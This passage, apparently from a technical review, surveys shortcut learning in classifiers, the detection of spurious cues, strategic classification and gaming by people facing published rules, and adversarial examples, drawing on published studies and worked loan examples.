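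The researchers tested the method on 7,387 photographs of skin lesions, to which they added marks such as noise and image compression. The method detected 32 of the 36 combinations of mark and correlation. The four it missed all involved light compression that had almost no effect on classifiers trained with it. Among marks with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses when the researchers reversed their relation to the label.

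The source of the image had the highest utility and detectability of the attributes already in the collection, and the researchers ranked it as the greatest concern, ahead of skin type, rulers and ink markings. They left out age, sex and the location of the lesion because these are clinically relevant. That decision required medical judgement because utility and detectability don't measure clinical relevance.

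An attribute with low utility can still bias a classifier. Bender and colleagues' scanner classifier was already biased when 62.5% of the scans from one machine and 37.5% from the other came from ill patients. At that imbalance, knowing the machine provides less than 0.05 of the one bit needed to determine the diagnosis. Screening also covers only recorded attributes, and it can't show whether a classifier will use them.

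Inspecting a trained model's internal representations doesn't settle whether it exploits a shortcut. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* found that how strongly a model encodes an attribute such as age is a poor measure of how much its predictions depend on that attribute. *ShortKit-ML*, a set of tools for examining these representations, combines several detectors to reduce false alarms. Three of its 12 benchmarked methods flagged artificial data that contained no shortcut. Requiring seven methods to agree removed these false alarms but would also have missed the weakest artificial shortcut, which only five methods detected.

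### Tests that separate the cue from the label

A better test uses examples in which the suspected cue is missing or points to the wrong label. Bolaños and colleagues built such tests for classifiers that recognise five sounds. For each target sound, they trained one classifier on recordings that also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and another on recordings without it. They tested both classifiers with and without the second sound. The scores average the recall for the target and for all other sounds combined, so 0.5 is chance:

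| Target and second sound | Trained with second sound, tested with it | Trained with second sound, tested without it | Trained without second sound, tested with it | Trained without second sound, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
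| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

Classifiers trained with the second sound did significantly worse without it in every case except the dog. The clock was available during training, but this test showed no sign that the classifier used it.

The bird result may be partly due to the windy recordings being easier, since the classifier trained without wind also scored 0.083 higher on them. That difference could explain nearly half of the 0.176 fall in the other classifier's score, though each score has a margin of error of about 0.07.

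Comparing the two classifiers on recordings without the second sound is a more useful way to judge harm. For cars, the classifier that had learned to use speech scored 0.767 and the other scored 0.807, a difference well within the margin of error. For liquids, they scored 0.579 and 0.829, so relying on speech had left the first classifier little better than chance.

When nobody can collect new examples, testers can divide the existing ones by the suspected cue, as the Warwick team did with tumours. They need a record of the cue for each example, and enough exceptions where the cue and the correct label don't match. An accuracy of 70% measured on 20 exceptions is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

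### Heatmaps and the horse pictures

If nobody suspects a particular cue, developers may turn to explanations of the classifier's decisions. A heatmap colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output $f(x)$ among the pixels so that their contributions $R_p$ add up to it:

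$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Researchers compared an older type of image classifier with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the older classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed this before. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the older classifier's score for "horse" and hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

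Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which calculates a heatmap for every image in a category and groups similar heatmaps into clusters. A person then decides whether each cluster represents a sensible strategy. For horses, SpRAy found four clusters. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one, on hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and on the tag in the other two, which contained upright and wide pictures respectively.

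SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had learned to use image padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was usually plain blue. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing the problem. Changing the padding strongly affected the output, which confirmed the finding.

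*Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes programs that now carry out these steps. The method still depends on a person noticing that a cluster is wrong, and on the cue occupying a recognisable place in the image.

### Explanations when the cue is unknown

The horse tag was easy to recognise once the heatmap highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested less favourable cases. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one category. They compared these classifiers with others that ignored the cues.

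The heatmaps highlighted a visible cue when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it, but they were much less reliable for blur. They also produced false alarms, highlighting the tag even for classifiers that did not rely on it. The similarity between those heatmaps and one showing only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

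A developer who doesn't know which cue a classifier exploits may examine only images without it. On such images, heatmaps from flawed and sound classifiers were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. The difference might come from the shortcut, or it might arise whenever two classifiers are trained separately. In practice, a developer usually has no sound version of the classifier for comparison.

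The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had received no warning about possible cues, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations lowered confidence but did not lead people to reject the classifier. With one kind, which lists the most influential training examples, the median rating for the sound classifier was also 3.

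When the researchers did warn participants, only one method lowered the median for a flawed classifier to 2. That method measures how strongly a chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the output, so someone must think of the concept first.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on a common scale. It is more hopeful, concluding that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The two findings may be compatible, since a statistical comparison could detect a trace that people miss when they look at a single model's explanations.

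### Cues proposed by language models

Language models can help by suggesting cues that nobody has thought to check. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, applied this to text classifiers, including ones trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their method has four main steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
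2. A program runs each pattern on 5,000 examples, tests whether it predicts a label in one part of the data, and keeps it only if the result holds in another part.
3. The researchers check whether the classifier overpredicts the associated label when the pattern is present but that label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning. A different language model checks the meaning, and the researchers measure how the classifier's output changes.

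The first two steps find available cues, and the last tests whether the classifier uses them. On MNLI, the method selected ten cues. Two were already well known: sentence pairs that share many words tend to be labeled "implies", and pairs with negative words in the second sentence tend to be labeled "contradicts". BERT used nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used six.

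In one pattern, the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". This pattern raised the odds of the label "contradicts" about tenfold, but the test did not show that either model used it. Even a strong association between a cue and a label is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on the cue.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. It found strongly predictive words, 13 of which had enough examples to test across two collections. By their measure, the classifiers used none of the 13. The classifiers could still have responded to the sentiment of words such as "wonderful", because the edits preserved each review's sentiment and tested whether the output depended on a particular word beyond the opinion it expressed. That is the right test for a shortcut, but the experiment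 used only one type of classifier and one training run.

The search misses some cues. In a collection of online comments, it found terms for six of the eight demographic groups that the collection's creators had labelled, but missed "male" and "female". It also can't find cues that a simple line of code can't express, such as a writer's style. In one section of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, none of the 95 candidate cues was significant. That section might contain no shortcuts, or only ones that such code can't express. In the safety section, apologetic refusals were a very strong sign of the preferred answer. The researchers did not test a reward model on this benchmark, so the result shows only that a model could use the cue.

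Bolaños and colleagues combined an explanation method with language models to name the cues their audio classifiers used. They silenced parts of each recording to find which moments affected the classifier's output, and kept only the most important tenth. Six audio language models described what remained. Another language model then looked for recurring descriptions across 30 recordings, and the researchers kept those that at least three of the six models agreed on.

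The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts that the earlier tests had found: laughter for applause, male speech for cars and speaking for liquids. For birds, it reported only "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to recognise this as wind. It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, the only case where the tests had found no shortcut.

The results for the applause classifier trained without laughter also included "explosion" and "beep." "Explosion" misdescribed the applause itself, while "beep" seems to have come from music that the method had cut short. The researchers did not count these as false alarms, because their score depended on whether the expected sound appeared. A developer who didn't know what to expect would have to investigate each one.

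### Editing the suspected cue

Editing is the most direct test of use, because it changes the cue and tries to leave everything else alone. Adebayo and colleagues used it to decide which of their classifiers were flawed. They took images that a classifier did not assign to category $j$, added the cue, and calculated how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \ne j\big)$$

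They called a classifier flawed if this exceeded 0.85, and sound if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and category.

The best test both removes the suspected cue and adds it to other images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag. Removing a cue can damage something else that the classifier needs, and adding one can change the output merely by making the image unfamiliar, as may have happened with the scale bars on moles. In the horse example, removing the tag lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari made the classifier label the car a horse. Neither problem alone is likely to explain both results.

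Edits to text are harder to control. When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their edited examples, 94 still had the right label. Their method often removed several cues at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each. On the online comments, BERT appeared to use all ten cues when they were removed together with others, but one no longer appeared to be used when it was removed separately.

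A change in output also doesn't establish harm. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if removing it lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average. If the classifier flags comments above 50%, a fall from 90% to 86% doesn't change the decision, but a fall from 52% to 48% does. Even when the decision changes, the new one may be worse than the old one. Measuring harm therefore requires correct labels for the affected cases and a realistic estimate of how often such cases occur.

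## What changes when people alter their inputs to get a better label?

Unlike a developer testing a suspected cue, a spammer edits a message to get it into an inbox. This kind of evasion changes the developer's problem because the inputs a classifier receives then depend on the rule it has learned. Moving a pneumonia classifier to a new hospital also causes distribution shift, but that shift would be the same whatever rule the classifier had learned.

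### Spam filters

Early spam filters often used naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from each word:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Here $x_i$ records whether word $i$ appears in the message. Words more common in spam raise the score, words more common in ordinary mail lower it, and the filter blocks messages that score above a threshold. These filters worked well until spammers learned to insert ordinary words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation.

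*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this as a game in which a spammer loses points for each change to a message and gains a fixed number if it gets through. A disguise is therefore worthwhile only if it loses fewer points than delivery gains. In the simplest version, each added word loses 1 point and delivery gains 20, so the spammer can add up to 20 words, starting with those that lower the message's spam score most.

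The filter's designers can work out this strategy too. Let $A(x)$ be the disguised version of spam message $x$. To judge a message $x'$, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the original messages that the spammer would have turned into $x'$:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form. Once the spammer added words, it missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93. The new filter also blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the ordinary filter blocked two messages. A message that looks like undisguised spam is probably innocent, because a spammer would have disguised it. The new filter did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, though the ordinary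 filter missed 408.

These results are favourable partly because the simulated spammer followed exactly the strategy that the new filter was designed to counter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding to each other, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Once the added words had appeared in enough spam, a retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of ordinary mail. The spammer then dropped them, and the next filter treated them as signs of ordinary mail again.

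### A published rule and a price for changing

People who apply for loans or school places adapt to the rules, as spammers do, but many of these applicants deserve to be accepted. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its standard form. It starts from a finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school used this fact for admissions, families would soon buy books they didn't read to improve their children's chances.

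In their model, the designer publishes a rule $f$, which gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. (The original uses 1 and −1, which changes only the scale.) A person with features $x$ then moves to the features $x'$ that maximise

$$f(x') - c(x, x')$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 1, so nobody pays more than 1 for it. The designer wants the decision $f(x')$ to match the correct label for the original features $x$.

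The main positive result is for costs that Hardt and colleagues call separable, which have the form

$$c(x, x') = \max\{0,\; c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}$$

The books are an example, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. Under such costs, people who want to be accepted change to the accepted features that cost least to reach. If those features have $c_2 = s$, the change is worthwhile for people with $c_1(x) > s - 1$. The rule's effect therefore depends only on $s$, however complicated the rule is. An algorithm can try different values of $s$ on labelled examples and keep the best one. With enough examples, its accuracy comes as close as the designer likes to the best that any rule could achieve against people who respond this way.

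This best possible accuracy may still be low. If books are cheap, no threshold will work well for a school that relies on them. The theorem guarantees only that the designer can quickly find a rule with close to the best possible accuracy.

For more general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a rule within $1/|X|^{\eta}$ of the best accuracy is NP-hard for any constant $\eta > 0$, where $|X|$ is the size of the population. No efficient algorithm can do this in every case unless P = NP. The result holds even if the designer knows everyone's correct label and the costs behave like ordinary distances. However, the margin shrinks as the population grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that always comes within, say, one percentage point of the best accuracy.

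### Raising the bar for a loan

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 600. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and the effort of adding each point offsets 0.01 of that, so applicants will add up to 100 points to get approved (assuming those who would just break even go ahead). If the bank publishes a cutoff of 600, everyone who starts at 500 or above can pass.

The bank can go back to accepting only the applicants it intended to accept by raising the bar to 700, because applicants who start at 600 can just reach it and those below 600 can't. But a qualified applicant with a score of 650, who would have been accepted under the old bar without changing anything, now has to raise their score by 50 points, at a cost of 0.5.

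Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this expense. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that qualified people ($y = 1$) would have to pay to be accepted:

$$B(f) = E\left[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x, x') \;\middle|\; y = 1\right]$$

If applicants' original scores are spread evenly between 400 and 800, the bank has these choices:

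| Published bar | Lowest original score that can pass | Correct decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | 75% | 0 |
| 650 | 550 | 87.5% | 0.06 |
| 700 | 600 | 100% | 0.25 |

Each increase in the bar adds 12.5 percentage points of accuracy, but the second adds three times as much burden as the first. A bank that cared about the burden on applicants might therefore stop at 650.

Milli and colleagues prove that the conflict is general when the difficulty of a change depends only on how much it raises a person's apparent chance of being qualified. Any rule that is more accurate after people respond than the rule the designer would have chosen without gaming also has a higher social burden. They argue that designers should consider the whole range of thresholds between the ordinary one and the most accurate one. After a disaster, for example, an aid organisation has no supplies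 to waste on people who game its rule, but the people who need help may find it very hard to prove their need.

### Unequal costs

Suppose the bank has two groups of applicants, and each added point costs 0.01 in group A but 0.02 in group B, perhaps because members of group B have less spare money to pay down debts. Members of group B can gain at most 50 points. With the bar at 700, the bank turns away qualified members of group B who start between 600 and 650. Lowering the bar to 650 lets them in, but also admits unqualified members of group A who start between 550 and 600. Any bar between 650 and 700 causes both kinds of error.

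*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) finds this pattern in a more general model with many features. The designer's best rule wrongly accepts some people in the group with lower costs and wrongly rejects some in the other group. Separate bars of 700 and 650 would solve the bank's problem, but designers can rarely treat groups differently, especially when the law protects group membership. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee of near-optimal accuracy doesn't apply here, because a qualified person and an unqualified person can end up with the same score. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) gives an algorithm that finds an approximately optimal rule for some kinds of unequal costs, but no algorithm can remove errors that every available bar would cause.

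Hu and colleagues show that a subsidy for the disadvantaged group can make both groups worse off and benefit only the designer. In the loan example, suppose the bank has set the bar at 650 because it worries more about losing good borrowers than about making bad loans. It then pays half of group B's costs, so a point costs both groups 0.01, and raises the bar to 700. The bank now makes no mistakes. But a member of group B with a score of 650 used to pass for free and now pays 0.5, while one with a score of 600 pays 1 either way. Nobody in either group gains, and the bank benefits as long as the subsidy costs less than the bad loans did.

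Even when two groups face the same costs, one can carry a larger burden if its qualified members start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues looked for this in 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Among borrowers who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than White borrowers. The researchers assumed a cost per point and found that the gap in burden between the two groups widened as the cutoff score rose. The difference in scores is real, but they did not observe anyone changing a score or measure what it cost, so the size of the burden is unknown.

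### Gaming and improvement

Gaming changes a person's features but not the correct label. Some borrowers, for instance, open extra credit lines just to raise their scores, which does not make them any more able to repay. In improvement, the correct label changes too, as it might when a borrower pays off a debt.

If every added point reflected a real improvement, the bank would have no reason to raise its cutoff. An applicant who raised their score from 550 to 600 would then be qualified. A cutoff of 700 would be no more accurate than one of 600, and it would make applicants work for points they didn't need.

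Milli and colleagues analyse only gaming, and accept that a burden may be worth imposing if it leads people to improve. They point to work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on designing classifiers that encourage useful effort. A 2020 paper by Miller and colleagues connected the distinction between gaming and improvement to causation. Designers who want to encourage improvement have to learn which features cause the outcome, according to the summary of that paper in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026). For example, if owning books predicts good marks but doesn't cause them, buying more books won't change a child's marks.

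### Causal features

Góis and colleagues ask how accurate a classifier can be if it uses only causal features. In their example, income affects whether a borrower repays, while education is only correlated with repayment because both depend on social background, which the bank can't see.

Suppose people with family support can repay a loan if they earn at least \$30,000, and people without it need \$40,000. The bank sees incomes but not family support, so it can't tell which applicants between \$30,000 and \$40,000 would repay. If it sets the bar at \$40,000, and people will raise their incomes by up to \$10,000 to get a loan, everyone who starts at \$30,000 or more will reach the bar and be able to repay. Those who start lower won't raise their incomes and couldn't have repaid, so the bank makes no mistakes. If people were willing to raise their incomes by up to \$20,000, more of them would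 reach the bar, and they too would repay.

The paper proves a general version of this result. A classifier that uses only causal features can reach zero error if the outcome is certain outside a limited range and people are willing to make large enough changes to move beyond that range. It remains error-free if people become willing to make even larger changes. A rule that also rewarded education would lack this guarantee, because an applicant could take a course that raised their score without making them more likely to repay.

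These are strong assumptions. Few people can raise their income by a third to get a loan, and even borrowers with high incomes sometimes default. When the assumptions fail, the classifier loses information by leaving out the other features. Góis and colleagues split its expected loss into one part due to this missing information and another due to the shift in the data. Using causal features alone is better only when, after people respond, relying on the other features would raise the loss more than leaving them out would.

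They also find that applicants can be better off in the long run if a bank anticipates their responses, because someone who gets an unaffordable loan by gaming the classifier may later default. This differs from the conclusion of Milli and colleagues because here the features can affect the outcome. The experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show how often real applicants would benefit.

### Improvement without a list of causes

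Designers often don't know which features are causal. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, avoid the question by assuming that the original relation between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features. If 73% of people with a score of 650 repay, someone who raises their score to 650 is assumed to have a 73% chance of repaying too, as if their label were drawn again at the new score.

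For a single feature, they prove that the most accurate bar lies between the ordinary bar and the one that would be best if all changes were gaming, or equals one of them. In the loan example, suppose the chance of repayment follows a logistic curve that passes through 50% at 600 and 73% at 650, and that scores are spread evenly over a wide range. The ordinary bar is 600 and the anti-gaming bar is 700. With improvement counted, the most accurate bar is about 684. A bar of 600 would admit many people who had raised their scores only to 600, where half of borrowers default. A higher bar leads them to improve further, but it also excludes some people who would have repaid.

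The method's results depend mostly on the assumption that changing a feature also changes the outcome it predicts. This is plausible for coursework that teaches something, but it would also predict better marks for a child whose parents bought many books. A designer who used this method for a feature that people can fake would overestimate how much people had improved and set the threshold too low.

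### People who misjudge the rule

All of these models assume that people know how the rule works and respond to it as well as possible. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) tested these assumptions with 100 people in the United States. Each participant advised an imaginary relative on how to spend ten hours improving a college application that an AI system would score. A bar chart showed the true weight of each part of the application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. The first four hours spent on any part added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each.

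When two parts had similar weights, 21 of 27 participants found the best way to divide the hours, and 14 of 25 did with four parts. When the weights were unequal, only 5 of 24 succeeded with two parts and 1 of 24 with four. In that last group, participants gave the most important part about four hours too few on average, and 18 of them spent time on a LinkedIn profile when the best division gave it none. Participants had nothing at stake and only one attempt, and real applicants might take more care or get advice. However, participants also had a complete and accurate description of the rule, which most applicants don't get.

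Such mistakes help the designer when unqualified people fail to game the rule, but hurt the designer when qualified people put their effort in the wrong place and miss a threshold they could have reached. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that the designer can gain or lose overall, depending on which is more common.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao et al., 2026) describes two ways in which a rule designed for rational people can fail. It can defend against gaming that never happens. If applicants feel each unit of cost as 2.25 units, a typical figure for loss aversion, they will raise their scores by only about 44 points to get a loan. If the cutoff is 700, qualified people who start between 600 and 655 will give up. The rule can also defend too little, if people overestimate their chances or fear rejection so much that they change their features more than the designer expected.

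The paper proposes training the classifier on responses predicted by prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. On six data sets, a classifier designed for rational people lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when the simulated people behaved irrationally. The new method was 9 to 13 points more accurate than that classifier on the same behaviour. But the simulation generated this behaviour from the same psychological mechanisms that the method assumes, which favours the method. With rational behaviour, the new method was slightly better on three data sets and up to 3.2 points worse on the other three. The experiment shows that a wrong model of people's responses can reduce accuracy, but not that this model is the right one for loan applicants.

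### Unknown costs and secret rules

A designer who misjudges what it costs people to raise their scores will set the cutoff in the wrong place. If the designer assumes a cost of 0.01 per point but the true cost is 0.02, applicants can raise their scores by only 50 points, and a cutoff of 700 excludes qualified people who start below 650. If the true cost is 0.005, everyone who starts at 500 or above can pass.

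Hardt and colleagues tested how much it matters if an algorithm misjudges how hard features are to change, using 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half the reviews were spam. They gave their algorithm a difficulty weight for each of 15 features, then simulated spammers with different weights. In one test, the vector of assumed weights was about 23 degrees away from the main part of the true difficulty, which also included a term that the algorithm ignored. The algorithm still outperformed a standard linear classifier once spammers did even a small amount of gaming. This is encouraging, but the standard classifier was not designed to anticipate gaming, and the spammers' responses were calculated rather than observed.

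Designers can instead keep the rule secret, as credit-scoring companies do. Hardt and colleagues object that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. The law may also require openness. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Since knowledge of how to game a system spreads gradually, they suggest starting with the ordinary bar and raising it over time.

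In the loan example, when the bank should raise its bar depends on how many applicants know the rule. Suppose only a tenth know it and the others leave their scores alone. With a bar of 600, the bank wrongly accepts 5% of unqualified applicants. With a bar of 700, it rejects 45% of the qualified ones, who didn't know they needed more points. A secret rule can therefore work well with the ordinary bar of 600, but only while few people know it, and the bank can't easily tell how many do.

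Secrecy also gives people with money or the right contacts an advantage in gaming a rule, because they are more likely to find out how it works. This is another form of the unequal costs that Hu and colleagues describe. Publishing the rule removes some of this advantage, although the participants in the college study struggled to use even a clear explanation.

The case for secrecy is strongest when people can easily change the features a classifier uses without changing the outcome it predicts. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good accuracy. A spam filter's designers lose little by hiding its list of words, since changing the words in spam doesn't make it legitimate. But if a bank hides the weight it gives to paying off debts, borrowers have less incentive to pay them off.

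## Do shortcuts and evasion come from the same weakness?

Anyone who reads a spammer's message can see the edits, but a classifier can also fail because of edits too small to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For an image $x$ and a target label $t$, they looked for the pixel change $r$ that minimises

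$$\lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = t$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes changes to images that people can hardly see but that make a classifier mislabel them. The researchers always found such a change, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich".

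Random noise is far less effective than adversarial changes. When noise left handwritten digits hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large fooled a classifier every time. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training images, so they were not just exploiting the peculiarities of one network.

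*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) treats evasion as a security problem and develops a way to measure how easily somebody could evade a classifier already in use.

If evasion works by altering the same unintended cues that cause accidental errors, removing those cues should reduce both problems, but the evidence only partly supports this.

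### Useful cues that people can't see

Suppose every pixel value in photographs of cats is on average 0.01 above some middle value, and in photographs of dogs 0.01 below it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each value varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, which hides the difference from people. A small colour photograph contains 3,072 such values. A classifier that adds up their differences from the middle value gets a total of about +31 for a cat and −31 for a dog, with random variation of about 5.5, so it is almost never wrong. Lowering every value in a cat photograph by 0.02 changes the total from about +31 to −31, and the classifier labels it a dog, although the picture looks much the same.

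Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave in this linear way. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, emphasise that the cue itself is informative. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

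$$E[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad E\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The brightness signal is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so nothing in it favors ears or a tail over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see.

To test whether real classifiers use such cues, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories:

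1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, they chose a new category, either at random or by a fixed rule (for example, "frog" for every dog).
3. They altered the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to the new category. To a person, it still showed the original object.
4. They relabelled the altered image with the new category.
5. They trained a new classifier on these images alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

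They repeated this on a version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, with the following accuracy on ordinary test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifier was trained only on images whose labels did not match what a person would see, yet its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs was far above the 10% expected from guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained information that also helps to classify unaltered photographs.

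The fixed rule provides the stronger evidence. With random labels, an alteration could add a faint trace of the new category's visible features, and a classifier could learn from that trace. Under the fixed rule, visible features consistently point to the wrong answer, so a classifier that learned from them would label real dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong.

Like the shortcuts in earlier sections, these brittle cues predict the label but are not what the designers had in mind. They may also mislead a classifier on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary classifier with one that had undergone adversarial training, which uses altered images with their correct labels to discourage reliance on brittle cues. Of 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs, 10.0% were classified correctly only by the ordinary classifier and 4.3% only by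 the adversarially trained one. The paper attributes the 4.3% to brittle cues that mislead the ordinary classifier.

Removing fine detail from those misclassified images corrected the ordinary classifier's answer for 31.8% of them. But almost any change would correct some answers in a group selected for being wrong. Cropping 2% from the edges, for example, removed about a third of the images from this group and added a similar number of others. When the researchers transferred the fine detail to other photographs, it produced the same wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. By contrast, adding the source tag from the horse pictures to a picture of a Ferrari made the classifier label it a horse.

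### Alterations that contain no useful cue

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that brittle cues can't explain every adversarial example. He searched for alterations that changed one classifier's answer but not the answers of ten others trained on the same task. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, limiting either the change to each pixel value or the total change:

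| Alteration | Fools the original classifier | Fools a newly trained classifier | Accuracy after training on the altered images | Share of test images given the fixed rule's wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on total | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

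Nakkiran's alterations fooled the original classifier almost every time, but a new classifier trained on the altered images learned nothing useful from the alterations. It learned from the visible objects instead, so it labeled ordinary dogs "frog".

He also built a task that has no brittle cues by any reasonable definition. Each image was all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, and became fragile by memorising the wrong labels, much as Puli and colleagues' linear model used noise to memorise exceptions.

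In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never meant their original experiment to rule out bugs. They argue that fixing bugs won't be enough, because a classifier without any would still use brittle cues. They also point out that Nakkiran's alterations don't transfer to other classifiers or teach a new one anything. This supports their view that adversarial examples transfer because different classifiers learn the same cues.

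*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) replicated both experiments and then estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. The researchers trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points. If an alteration fooled the original but hardly affected the copies' average output, they counted it as a bug in that one classifier. By their loosest cut-off, bugs made up 39.6% of successful alterations when each pixel value could change by at most 3 of its 255 steps, 14.5% at 5 steps and 0.2% at 8. This suggests that small alterations often exploit faults in a particular classifier, but that larger ones mostly exploit cues shared by separately trained classifiers.

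The two weaknesses also respond differently to the same training method. Sharpness-aware minimization, which favours parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 3 steps from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change needed to manipulate the shared cues remained at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

### Are brittle cues really shortcuts?

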